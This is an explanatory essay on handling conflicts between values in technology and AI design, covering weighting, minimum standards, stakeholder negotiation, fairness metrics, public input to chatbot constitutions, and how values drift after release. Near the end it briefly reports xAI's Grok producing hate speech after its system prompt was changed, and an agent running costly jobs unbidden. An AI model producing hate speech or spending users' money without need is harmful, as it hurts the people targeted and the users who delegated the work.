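| How to specify it | Everyone would hide short pauses, but some say five minutes and others ten | A trial of both limits |

It helps designers to find out whether a group disagrees about what a value means or about how much weight it deserves. Two people who mean different things by "privacy" are unlikely to settle their disagreement by arguing about how important it is.

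A team also has to notice a conflict before it can address it. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes that developers start with deliberately conservative assumptions about what stakeholders value. For example, the system at first gives comfort only weak support, so that conflicts over comfort show up early. Developers then simulate typical encounters between the traffic system and software agents that represent the stakeholders, and revise the assumptions until the model reflects what stakeholders expect. Because the simulations can reveal only objections that the developers anticipated, the paper also proposes collecting feedback once the system is in use.

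### Privacy against explainability

NarxCare is a software platform meant to identify a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Van de Poel cites a patient called Kathryn, who couldn't get opioids because of her high risk score. The score probably reflected medicine for her pets. An explanation of the score might have exposed the mistake, but listing someone's prescriptions also reveals them to whoever reads the explanation.

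He compares three designs, A, B and C. Suppose, for example, that A shows the doctor only the score, B adds the main reasons in general terms, and C lists every prescription behind the score. He gives privacy a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2, multiplies each design's score on a value by that value's weight, and adds up the results for each design.

| Design | Privacy score | Explainability score | Weighted total |
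|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16 |

A wins, so Kathryn gets no explanation. But this result depends on the weights. If privacy has weight *p* and explainability has weight *e*, A beats C when 5*p* + *e* > 2*p* + 5*e*, which simplifies to *p*/*e* > 4/3. The ratio in the table is 3/2, only slightly above that. With weights of 5 and 4, privacy still counts for more than explainability, but C wins by 30 to 29. Hardly anyone could say whether privacy is 1.5 times as important as explainability or only 1.25 times.

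No set of weights can make B win, because it beats A only if explainability has more weight than privacy, and it beats C only if privacy has more than twice the weight of explainability. Yet B is the only design that does tolerably well on both values, and the only one left if the team requires a score of at least 3 on each.

So when a team chooses between weighted totals and minimum scores, it also decides whether B can win. In the COPD workshop, the rule of always giving the most cautious advice similarly overrode the group's careful ranking. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns that different ways of combining values are likely to benefit different stakeholders. With NarxCare, a patient who takes medicine she would rather keep private does best under A, and a patient with a mistaken score does best under C. It would be sensible to agree on the procedure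 before anyone knows the scores, because afterwards a team can pick the one that gives it the design it wanted.

### What is wrong with adding up scores?

Van de Poel points out that a calculation isn't necessarily more objective than other approaches, because the result can depend on arbitrary choices such as the measurement scale. Suppose the team doubles all the explainability scores, as if it had marked them out of ten instead of five, and keeps the same weights. A now gets 19, B 21 and C 26, so A drops from first place to last. A careful team would adjust the weights to compensate, but to do that it has to know how much a point on each scale is worth, which is what it was struggling to decide.

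Ranking the designs on each value, instead of giving them points, wouldn't give the team an all-purpose formula for choosing between them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general rule can combine several people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. One condition is that if everybody prefers one option to another, the group should too. Another is that the order of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. The proof applies equally to rankings of designs on different values, though a team can still settle a particular case.

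There is also a philosophical objection that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured in a common unit. Someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum of money arguably hasn't understood what friendship is. A hospital might likewise refuse to say how much explainability would justify revealing a patient's psychiatric history.

Choices between incommensurable values need not all be arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. People can then choose by committing themselves to one. A hospital could commit to being a place that always gives patients its reasons, and choose C on that basis. This approach is more attractive when the people making the commitment also bear its harms, but here patients would lose privacy because of the hospital's commitment.

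### Ten experts weigh the values of a smart meter

Teams that do use weights learn little from asking people to rate each value separately, because people can call every value very important. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the hidden instructions that developers give chatbots, participants therefore also had to choose only five of thirteen values. When they judged the benefits and risks of the instructions, they divided 100 points among a set of principles, so giving more to one meant giving less to another.

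The best-worst method uses comparisons to assign weights to values. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (Van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues, 2019) applies it to smart meters, which automatically send data on a household's energy use to the energy company. The Netherlands had planned to make the meters compulsory, but neglect of ethical issues such as privacy contributed to a delay of several years.

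Each person picks the most and least important values from a list. They then rate how much more important the top value is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the bottom value, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). With eight values, that takes 13 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

Suppose a claims handler puts privacy first and low cost last. She rates privacy as twice as important as fairness and six times as important as cost, and fairness as three times as important as cost. Her answers fit together perfectly, so the weights are 0.6 for privacy, 0.3 for fairness and 0.1 for cost. If she had said that fairness was five times as important as cost, they wouldn't fit, because two times five is ten, not six. In that case, a computer finds the weights that make the largest mismatch, *ξ*, as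 small as possible:

Minimise *ξ*, where |*privacy* − 2 × *fairness*| ≤ *ξ*, |*privacy* − 6 × *cost*| ≤ *ξ* and |*fairness* − 5 × *cost*| ≤ *ξ*

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. They come out to about 0.58 for privacy, 0.33 for fairness and 0.08 for cost, with a mismatch of 0.08. The closer the mismatch is to zero, the more consistent her answers were.

Van de Kaa and colleagues calculated average weights for three kinds of acceptance. For acceptance by households, privacy had the highest weight (0.157), followed by security and safety (0.147), usability (0.135) and comfort (0.127). Distributive justice, the fair sharing of costs and benefits, had the lowest (0.048). Privacy also had the highest weight for acceptance by society (0.176), compared with 0.150 for environmental sustainability. For acceptance by the market, cost-effectiveness had the highest weight (0.159),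 and privacy wasn't on the list. The average mismatches were all below 0.06.

Van de Kaa and colleagues call this the first hard evidence that guaranteeing privacy matters for acceptance. That claim is too strong, because they didn't survey households. They asked ten experts, including managers at grid operators, consultants and PhD candidates, to imagine what the general public would think, and derived the weights from their answers. The small mismatches show that the experts' answers were consistent, but the public might still disagree with them. The researchers themselves question whether single experts can speak for households, and present the study as a proof of concept.

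A designer who used the household weights could accept a three-point loss in distributive justice for a one-point gain in privacy, and the design's overall score would still rise. Families who struggle to pay for electricity might disagree with that trade-off.

Asking households directly would be better, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty. Van de Kaa and colleagues acknowledge that an average of what individuals value isn't necessarily something they value together. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) says it is "quite challenging" to find a fair and transparent way to select and weight a community's values. Weights based on what people accept also don't establish that the result is morally acceptable.

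### Setting minimum standards

If some values shouldn't be traded off, a team can treat them as limits. Van de Kaa and colleagues suggest removing the options that break those limits and using weights only to choose among the rest. Setting minimum standards and accepting any design that meets them is called satisficing. It doesn't require measuring values in a common unit, and it prevents a very high score on one value from making up for a very low score on another.

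The obvious weakness is that somebody has to set the minimum. In the NarxCare example, a minimum of 2 leaves both B and C, a minimum of 3 leaves only B, and a minimum of 4 leaves nothing. Van de Poel suggests that the minimum might come from legal requirements. He also asks whether "good enough" is good enough, since a team that has met the minimum may stop looking for a better design. A minimum can also rule out a design that narrowly misses it. A minimum of 3 excludes C, which is one point short on privacy but by far the easiest to explain.

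### Specifying the values again

Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, arrange values in a circle, with related ones side by side and competing ones facing each other. Privacy is next to security and opposite explainability. The arrangement is meant to show people where they will have to negotiate.

Van de Poel thinks that conflicts usually arise between specifications of values, not between the values themselves. Privacy will conflict with explaining a score based on personal information if it means collecting no such information, but it may not if it means collecting information only with consent. Explainability can also mean several things, including showing how an algorithm learned, why it produced a particular result, or what reasons support a decision. He adds that it matters who gets the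 explanation. Kathryn needed to know which prescriptions had raised her score, and telling only her would have revealed nothing about her to anyone else.

Refrigerator makers solved a real conflict in this way. When they had to replace a coolant that damaged the ozone layer in the 1990s, they first took safety to mean that the new coolant must not burn. This ruled out propane and isobutane, which contribute much less to global warming than the non-flammable coolant the industry preferred. European manufacturers later adopted these flammable coolants after they specified safety as a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator and found they could achieve this.

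A team risks weakening a value until the conflict disappears. In the biofuel hierarchy, for example, the team could change the requirement that a fuel crop not compete with food for farmland into a requirement that it compete as little as possible. The conflict would then be much easier to manage, but food prices might still rise. The team can check for this by asking whether it would have accepted the new specification before it knew about the conflict.

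### Inventing a way out

Engineers can sometimes reduce a conflict between values by inventing a new option. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the authorities planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt estuary. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because a dam would stop the tides and the water would lose its salt. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open unless a flood threatened. The barrier greatly eased the conflict, though a permanent dam would have been safer and higher dikes would have been better for wildlife.

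In *Values in Design and Responsible Innovation*, Taebi (2021) discusses airport body scanners, which raise questions of security, privacy and safety. Designers can remove much of the conflict between security and privacy by showing security staff a generic outline with suspicious objects marked on it, instead of an image of the passenger's body.

*A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) describes a music service that supports independent artists. Ordinary recommendation systems tend to suggest popular or familiar music, which is useful to many listeners but makes it hard for lesser-known musicians to find an audience. Muhlenbach's team first drew up an "ethical matrix", a table of what each value means for each group of stakeholders. They then built a function that favours music neither too similar to what a listener likes nor too different from it. A fan of trip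 hop might get dub or acid house, but not hard rock. The system can also steer listeners towards artists it recommends less often.

Muhlenbach presents this function as a way to respect values that seem contradictory. It is a good compromise, but the values still compete, because listeners who dislike the bolder suggestions get more familiar music. If most listeners dislike them, the lesser-known artists are no better off than before.

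Van de Poel warns that innovation can turn into a technological fix, and that sometimes no design will resolve the conflict. A better explanation would not have helped Kathryn much if her doctor had to follow the score anyway.

### When people still disagree

These strategies are of little use when stakeholders can't agree on which values to protect, but designers can then use value dams and flows, a method from value sensitive design. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders, even a few, strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it. A value flow is a feature that most stakeholders want because of their values, and designers should usually include it.

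Miller and colleagues developed the method in 2007 for a system in which a company's employees shared computer code. Recording people's searches was a dam because it threatened their privacy, so the designers left out any record of who had searched for what. Reporting how often others used a piece of code, and how they ranked it, was a flow, so the designers included both usage figures and user rankings.

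A feature counts as a dam if even a few stakeholders strongly oppose it. This protects minorities, but only if designers ask for their views. In the insurance office, 28 of the 40 managers want the timeline to flag older staff. Their support makes the feature look like a flow, but objections from the older staff could make it a dam.

Strong opposition can also block every option. If the claims handlers strongly oppose a timeline with names and the managers strongly oppose one without them, both versions are dams. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026) object in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* that the method adds up people's responses without considering who has power over whom, or whether the differences between groups matter ethically. A manager who would lose a convenience could then count for as much as a claims handler who might lose her job.

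Herrmann and colleagues propose that stakeholders negotiate trade-offs by comparing how alternative versions of a system would behave, for instance in workshops. They also want the team to document which values it put first, what compromises it made and how these relate to the stakeholders' views. These records would let a claims handler see what she had given up and challenge it later. Herrmann and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and leave it to future work to show how teams can manage trade-offs in practice.

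A written record doesn't make the bargaining fair, though. If talks fail, the company can buy a different monitoring tool, while a claims handler with a mortgage may have no other job to go to. She might accept the ten-minute limit because she expects something worse if she refuses. A compromise can then favour the powerful, as Van de Poel warns.

He also suggests deliberation aimed at what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Rawls wanted to explain how citizens with different religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Stakeholders in a design could agree on requirements without agreeing on the values behind them. One claims handler may support showing pauses only in team totals because she wants privacy. Another may not care who sees her pauses but support the same requirement because she thinks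 it unfair to judge individuals by a model that mistakes phone calls for idleness. They don't need to settle which of them is right before the developers start work.

Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which people keep only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. If the company accepts team totals only because it fears a strike, it will probably bring the names back once the fear passes. A manager who thinks it wrong to spy on people has a reason to keep the totals even then.

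But agreement on requirements can break down when the facts change. Suppose a later version of the model recognises phone calls almost perfectly. The claims handler who objected to unfair labels may now be happy to see individual timelines, while her colleague objects as much as before. They would then have to argue about privacy, which the team totals had let them avoid.

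## How do agreed values enter an AI system, and do they hold in use?

Suppose the managers and claims handlers at the insurance office now agree that the monitoring tool should protect privacy, treat people fairly, and show pauses only as team totals. The developers then have to build software that does this and keeps doing it after the project ends. Design for values assumes that a technology's design can carry values, though some philosophers deny this.

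### Can a thing carry a value?

Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, argues that artefacts are neutral and that values belong to people, who endorse some state of affairs and act to bring it about. Taking a bridge apart reveals steel and concrete, but no values. Someone who agrees with Pitt can still condemn a murderer, and even the engineer who designed the gun, without condemning the gun.

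Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes (2014) disagree. They think an artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and, as a result, using it properly tends to bring the value about. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from floods and it does so. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, even if its makers wanted to help patients. A bread knife doesn't embody killing, although someone could use it to kill, because nobody designed it for that.

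Unintended harm is harder to fit into this account. A recommender system may keep people among opinions like their own for years, though its designers only wanted to serve customers. Because it wasn't designed to have this effect, the system doesn't embody disrespect for the truth. Defenders of the account can answer that designers have a duty to redesign the system once they know about a systematic harm, and that until they do, it fails to embody respect for the truth. This answer rightly holds the designers responsible, but it is an indirect way to describe a product that misleads people every day.

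Michael Klenk (2021) objects that the account makes an artefact's values hard to discover and impossible to change. If a second manufacturer makes an exact copy of a product for different reasons, the two objects could embody different values, and nobody could tell them apart by examining them. If the designer's intentions fix the value at the start, it stays the same even when people find an entirely new use for the artefact.

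Klenk relies instead on affordances, the actions that a thing makes possible for particular people in particular circumstances. An artefact embodies a positive value if it affords something we have reason to welcome, and a negative one if it affords something we have reason to oppose. An assault rifle, for example, affords killing whatever its inventor intended, even if no one ever uses it.

This account has a problem because most things afford many actions. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a man spends years murdering someone with a spoon. A spoon should not count as morally similar to a rifle, so the account needs to allow for degrees. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) accepts Klenk's objections but finds his version of the account insufficient, and proposes grading affordances by their force. A rifle would then strongly invite its user to kill, while a spoon would hardly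 do so.

Each account has a different use for the insurance office. An outside auditor should examine affordances, because she can't observe the developers' intentions but can use the dashboard to test how easily a manager can watch one employee. The people who maintain the software need to know the intentions as well. If the system stores no pause times only because the server is small, it affords privacy today, but when the company buys a bigger server, nobody will know there was any privacy to protect.

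A defender of neutrality could describe all this without mentioning values in artefacts, by referring only to developers' intentions, managers' habits, and a screen that makes some actions easier than others. The practical advice is mostly the same whoever is right, because developers can foresee that a screen with names on it will help managers watch people. The neutrality thesis becomes harmful when a supplier uses it to claim that only the customer is responsible for what the tool does.

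### Three ways for a good intention to fail

Intended values are those the designers aim for, embodied values are those the design supports when people use it properly, and realised values are those that result in practice. The three can differ even if everyone on the project is sincere.

The office's developers intend to protect privacy, so their dashboard shows totals only for groups of eight or more. But it also lets the manager choose who is in the group. He looks up the total for nine people, including the claims handler, then removes her and looks up the total for the remaining eight. Subtracting the second total from the first gives him her figure for the afternoon. Each screen meets the minimum group size, but the design doesn't embody the value of privacy, so the developers have to change it, for instance by fixing the membership of each team.

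After they do, a manager asks his staff to write down their own pauses and email him the list on Fridays. The design now embodies privacy, but privacy is not realised in the office. The company needs a rule against such requests, because a new version of the software would not help.

Then teams that handle medical claims start to look slow, and staff begin leaving those claims for others. The design still protects privacy, but badly injured customers wait longer for their money. Nobody had thought about the customers, so the design team has to revise its intended values before it can improve the design.

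The team should find out which of these has happened before it changes anything, because the remedies differ. A single bad outcome may not require a redesign. For example, one crash doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since misuse or a freak event may have caused it.

Van de Poel recommends testing whether a prototype realises the intended value when people use it as planned, and how well the value holds up under unexpected use. The second test might catch the manager's subtraction, preferably with a tester who looks for ways to misuse the system. Prototypes are less likely to reveal effects that depend on many people's behaviour over time. His example is a product that uses less energy and is cheaper to run, so people use it more and cancel out the saving.

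### Where a value enters a learning system

A learning system gets its rules from training, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software. Developers choose what the model should predict, what it learns from and what counts as a good answer, so values enter through choices that can look purely technical. The table shows invented examples from the insurance office.

| Entry point | Possible choice | What can get lost |
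|---|---|---|
| Target variable: what the model predicts | Time without typing, as a stand-in for pausing | Thinking, reading and talking to customers |
| Data and labels | Managers label the training examples | What claims handlers know about their own work |
| Objective: what training rewards | As few wrong labels as possible | Who has to live with the remaining errors |
| Written principles | An instruction to "be fair" for the language model that writes weekly summaries | The conception of fairness that people agreed on |
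| Threshold | A red label at 50 per cent confidence | The difference in harm between two kinds of mistake |
| Interface and human review | The manager can overrule a label | The claims handler's own say |
| Evaluation | Accuracy on last year's recordings | Any kind of work that has changed since |

A badly chosen target is especially dangerous because every later step can work perfectly. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted future health-care costs as a convenient measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients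 receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A training objective that averages over all cases can hide failures in a small group of them. If one stretch of work in twenty involves reading a medical report, a model can mislabel all of those stretches and still be 95 per cent accurate. Developers can give such cases more weight in training, but only if they know about them and have labels that identify them.

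Correcting one measured problem can also create another. Herrmann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models attributed stereotypically masculine statements to women more often than stereotypically feminine statements to men. This suggests that attempts to remove gender bias had overcorrected.

### When fairness becomes one metric

Herrmann and colleagues also note that some notions of fairness are incompatible. Suppose, for example, that the software finds 100 stretches without typing for staff over fifty and 100 for younger staff. The older staff handle harder claims and spend more of this time thinking, so fewer of their stretches are real pauses.

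| | Over fifty | Under fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Real pauses | 20 | 50 |
| Real pauses that the model labels "pause" | 16 | 40 |
| Stretches of work that it labels "pause" | 4 | 10 |
| Share of real pauses it finds | 80% | 80% |
| Share of its "pause" labels that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of work it mislabels as a pause | 5% | 20% |

The model mislabels the younger employees' work four times as often as the other group's, even though it is fair by two other measures. It detects the same share of real pauses in both groups, and its labels are equally reliable for both.

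Better programming can't make all three measures equal while the groups pause at different rates and the model still mislabels some work. If *p* is the share of stretches that are real pauses, *d* the share of real pauses the model finds, and *v* the share of its "pause" labels that are right, then the share of work it mislabels, *f*, has to be:

*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *d*

Suppose software that predicts reoffending flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of flagged people in each group go on to reoffend. If the groups have different reoffending rates, the software must wrongly flag a different share of the non-reoffenders in each group, unless everyone it flags reoffends. Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relationship in a 2017 study of such software.

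A developer given the requirement "treat older and younger staff fairly" still has to decide what to equalise. A manager about to act on a label may care most about how likely it is to be right. A claims handler who has worked all afternoon would probably care more about her chance of being labelled idle. Both concerns are reasonable, and the developer can't choose between the two measures by looking at the data.

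### Thresholds, reviewers and tests

The threshold contains a moral judgement too, though software often comes with a default. Suppose the office thinks that calling work a pause is nine times as bad as missing a real pause. It should then label a stretch a pause only if the probability of a pause is at least 90 per cent. At that point, a 10 per cent chance of the worse mistake balances a 90 per cent chance of the milder one. More generally:

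threshold = harm of a false label / (harm of a false label + harm of a missed pause)

A threshold of 50 per cent treats the two mistakes as equally bad, though probably nobody in the office believes they are. The company loses a little money when the model misses a pause, while the claims handler may lose her job over a false label. The formula makes visible how the two mistakes are weighed, but it assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that one person's harm can offset another's benefit.

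Teams often add a human reviewer to catch the model's errors. Herrmann and colleagues are sceptical of this, because these reviewers often lack the information, authority and context they need. The system may also determine which options they see. A manager who can overrule a red label but sees only a red bar has no reason to think the label is wrong. He could listen to a recording of the phone call, but that would further reduce the claims handler's privacy.

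Which of these failures a team notices depends on how it evaluates the system. Herrmann and colleagues note that a system can have the right technical qualities without serving the value they were meant to support. A simpler interface, for example, may score well on usability but leave out information that some disabled users need. They recommend that teams measure how a system behaves, say which interpretation of the value they are measuring, and ask the people affected whether the system respects it. They also suggest changing the inputs slightly to see how sensitive the outcome is. The office could replay the afternoon with the phone call moved to a different hour and check whether anything changes that shouldn't.

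### From public input to a model's behaviour

Written principles are the easiest entry point for outsiders to read, and two AI companies have invited the public to influence theirs.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise. The participants roughly represented the country by age, gender, income and region. They voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

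The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar statements and rewrote the most widely supported ones as principles for training. About half the ideas in this "constitution" overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles. A model also compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices serve as the reward for further training. The two trained models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and had similar political leanings. People who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public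 model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test of stereotypes.

This is good evidence that principles from the public can be built into a working model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, since a test of stereotypes covers only a few of their principles. The procedure also favoured agreement. Polis identified two groups with different opinions, and the constitution excluded statements that divided them, such as proposals to put the common good before individual rights or to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Excluding these statements was reasonable, but it left the model without public guidance on some of the questions that most needed it.

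The public model was a research experiment. Its most visible effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI tried a different procedure in 2025 for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to its report, *Collective alignment*, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests and explained their preferences. OpenAI compared their rankings with those the Model Spec implied, found that they mostly matched, and used the differences to draft changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected a few, including a proposal to allow more political persuasion tailored to individuals.

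Ranking actual answers is probably a better way to find out what people value than asking for general rules, because a person can support "impartiality" but dislike every impartial answer she sees. However, the reported result was a revised document, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the changes. This makes it harder to tell what the participants changed in practice. In both exercises, the company chose the questions and decided how to use the participants' responses.

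### Why the promise weakens after release

An engineer who has inspected a dike can be fairly confident about how it will perform next year, since a dike doesn't learn. Developers of a learning system know much less about how it will behave, because they haven't specified its behaviour for every case, they have tested only a sample of cases, and retraining can change it.

Suppose the office's model is right about 80 per cent of medical reports and 90 per cent of other work, and medical reports make up a tenth of the total. Overall accuracy is 89 per cent. After retraining, the model is right about 60 per cent of medical reports and 95 per cent of the rest. Overall accuracy has risen to 91.5 per cent, so the developers release the new version. But the model now gets twice as many medical reports wrong as before, and the people who complained about this problem are worse off.

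A system can also stop serving a value without any change to the model. If the company starts using the team totals to decide which office to close, claims handlers have a new reason to fear the totals. In a system based on a language model, a one-minute edit to the system prompt could remove values that a thousand people spent weeks discussing. The system prompt is the hidden set of instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing hate speech, and xAI blamed unauthorised changes to its prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* traces how xAI then deleted an instruction that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, added a similar one three days later, and after three more days told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of xAI or Elon Musk.

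Such changes are why Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel's version of value sensitive design (2021) continues after release. Because people may not understand how a system has learned something, Umbrello and van de Poel want teams to pay particular attention to transparency and accountability. They also want teams to separate the good a system should promote from the values it must respect while doing so.

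Their example is a COVID-19 contact-tracing app that should promote public health and respect people's privacy and freedom. If shops began refusing entry to anyone without the app, using it would become almost compulsory, even if its code stayed the same. The team would notice this only if it was still monitoring how the app was used.

Developers can protect some values by enforcing them outside the part of the system that learns. In the insurance office, ordinary code could delete every pause under ten minutes before the model's output reached a screen or a database. Retraining the model couldn't undo this. But a fixed rule can't ensure that the labels are fair, because that depends on what the model has learned. To check fairness, the office could keep a set of recordings that claims handlers have labelled, test every new version on it, and report the results separately for each kind of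 work. Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw a version that fails.

Herrmann and colleagues think value sensitive design still offers little support for this later work, and in particular no way for stakeholders to renegotiate values after release. Their proposal, also untested, is a cycle from earlier research in which people design the first version together, let it grow through use, and periodically stop to reorganise what has accumulated.

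### When the values change

The system may stay the same while the values around it change. Van de Poel distinguishes five ways values can change. The table's examples of changes in relevance and importance are invented, and the others are his.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges or becomes prominent | Sustainability gained importance in the later twentieth century |
| An existing value becomes relevant to the technology | Claims handlers start working from home, so the timeline reveals something about family life |
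| The relative importance of values | After a data leak, the office puts security before detailed totals |
| The best conception of a value | Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel watched even when it wasn't recording, so designers had to consider privacy in physical space as well as privacy of information |
| The specification of a value | Safety requires different things of a plastic or composite ship than of a steel one |

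A single technology can go through more than one of these changes. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) notes that sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technologies only with the energy transition. Designers of wind turbines had mainly sustainability in mind, and the turbines then raised the problem of noise.

A team shouldn't treat every change in people's opinions as a reason to redesign. With Google Glass, people noticed something that the old idea of privacy didn't cover. But if the claims handlers stop objecting to the timeline after two years, they may have just got used to it.

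### What users want to see and control

Users can help monitor a system only if they can find out when it changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* surveyed 109 users about system prompts. Eighty-nine per cent wanted some transparency about them, although 73 per cent accepted that publishing them carried security risks. Fifty-five per cent wanted access to information about the prompt after a system update. Seventy-nine per cent wanted some control, but only 8 per cent wanted to edit the prompts freely. More preferred to set their own preferences or choose from preset options.

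Asking for transparency in a survey takes no effort, and the study doesn't show how many people would read the prompts if they were disclosed. The nine Anthropic prompts the researchers collected averaged almost 12,000 characters. The participants were also all users, many of them frequent users. Someone who doesn't use the chatbot but whose job application it summarises would have more reason to worry about its hidden instructions and less chance of seeing them.

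Users have to make more of these decisions when they delegate work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can open files, use accounts and send messages. A language model labelled each post with the value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the agent's use had met that value, and what happened as a result.

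Overall, the posts described the value as met 55 per cent of the time. The figure was 68 per cent in posts about how well the agent did a task, 35 per cent in posts about cost, 29 per cent in posts about the work of supervising it, and 11 per cent in posts about risk. The low figure for risk is partly to be expected, since people seldom write about a risk to say that there is no problem. The researchers counted posts, not people, so someone who complained ten times could count ten times. Six people checked the labels on 400 posts, but they could see the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree.

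The individual posts are more informative about how values fail. One user found that the agent was running an expensive model 48 times a day to check its schedule. Another reported that the default settings let anyone who found the computer's network address control the agent. In both cases, the user's money or security depended on a setting that somebody had chosen before the task began, and the agent had not given a bad answer.

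Ma and colleagues call this "value-sensitive delegation". They argue that many of the values at stake depend on the limits users set on the agent, such as what it may spend, which files it may open and when it must ask permission, and on when users can change those limits. Three users had systems that included human oversight, but it was workable in only one. That user required human approval before the agent sent any message, and found this easy to live with. Another had already authorised a task but kept getting requests to approve its steps, and a third had approval windows that never appeared.

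These findings suggest that designers should give as much thought to default permissions and spending limits as to the model's answers. The model still matters, since it was the part of the agent that people discussed most often. Most of the posts are weak evidence about people who never chose to use an agent. If the insurance manager connected an agent to the timeline and the personnel files and asked it to draft appraisals, he would decide what it could read, and the claims handler would have no settings to change unless the developers had given her some.
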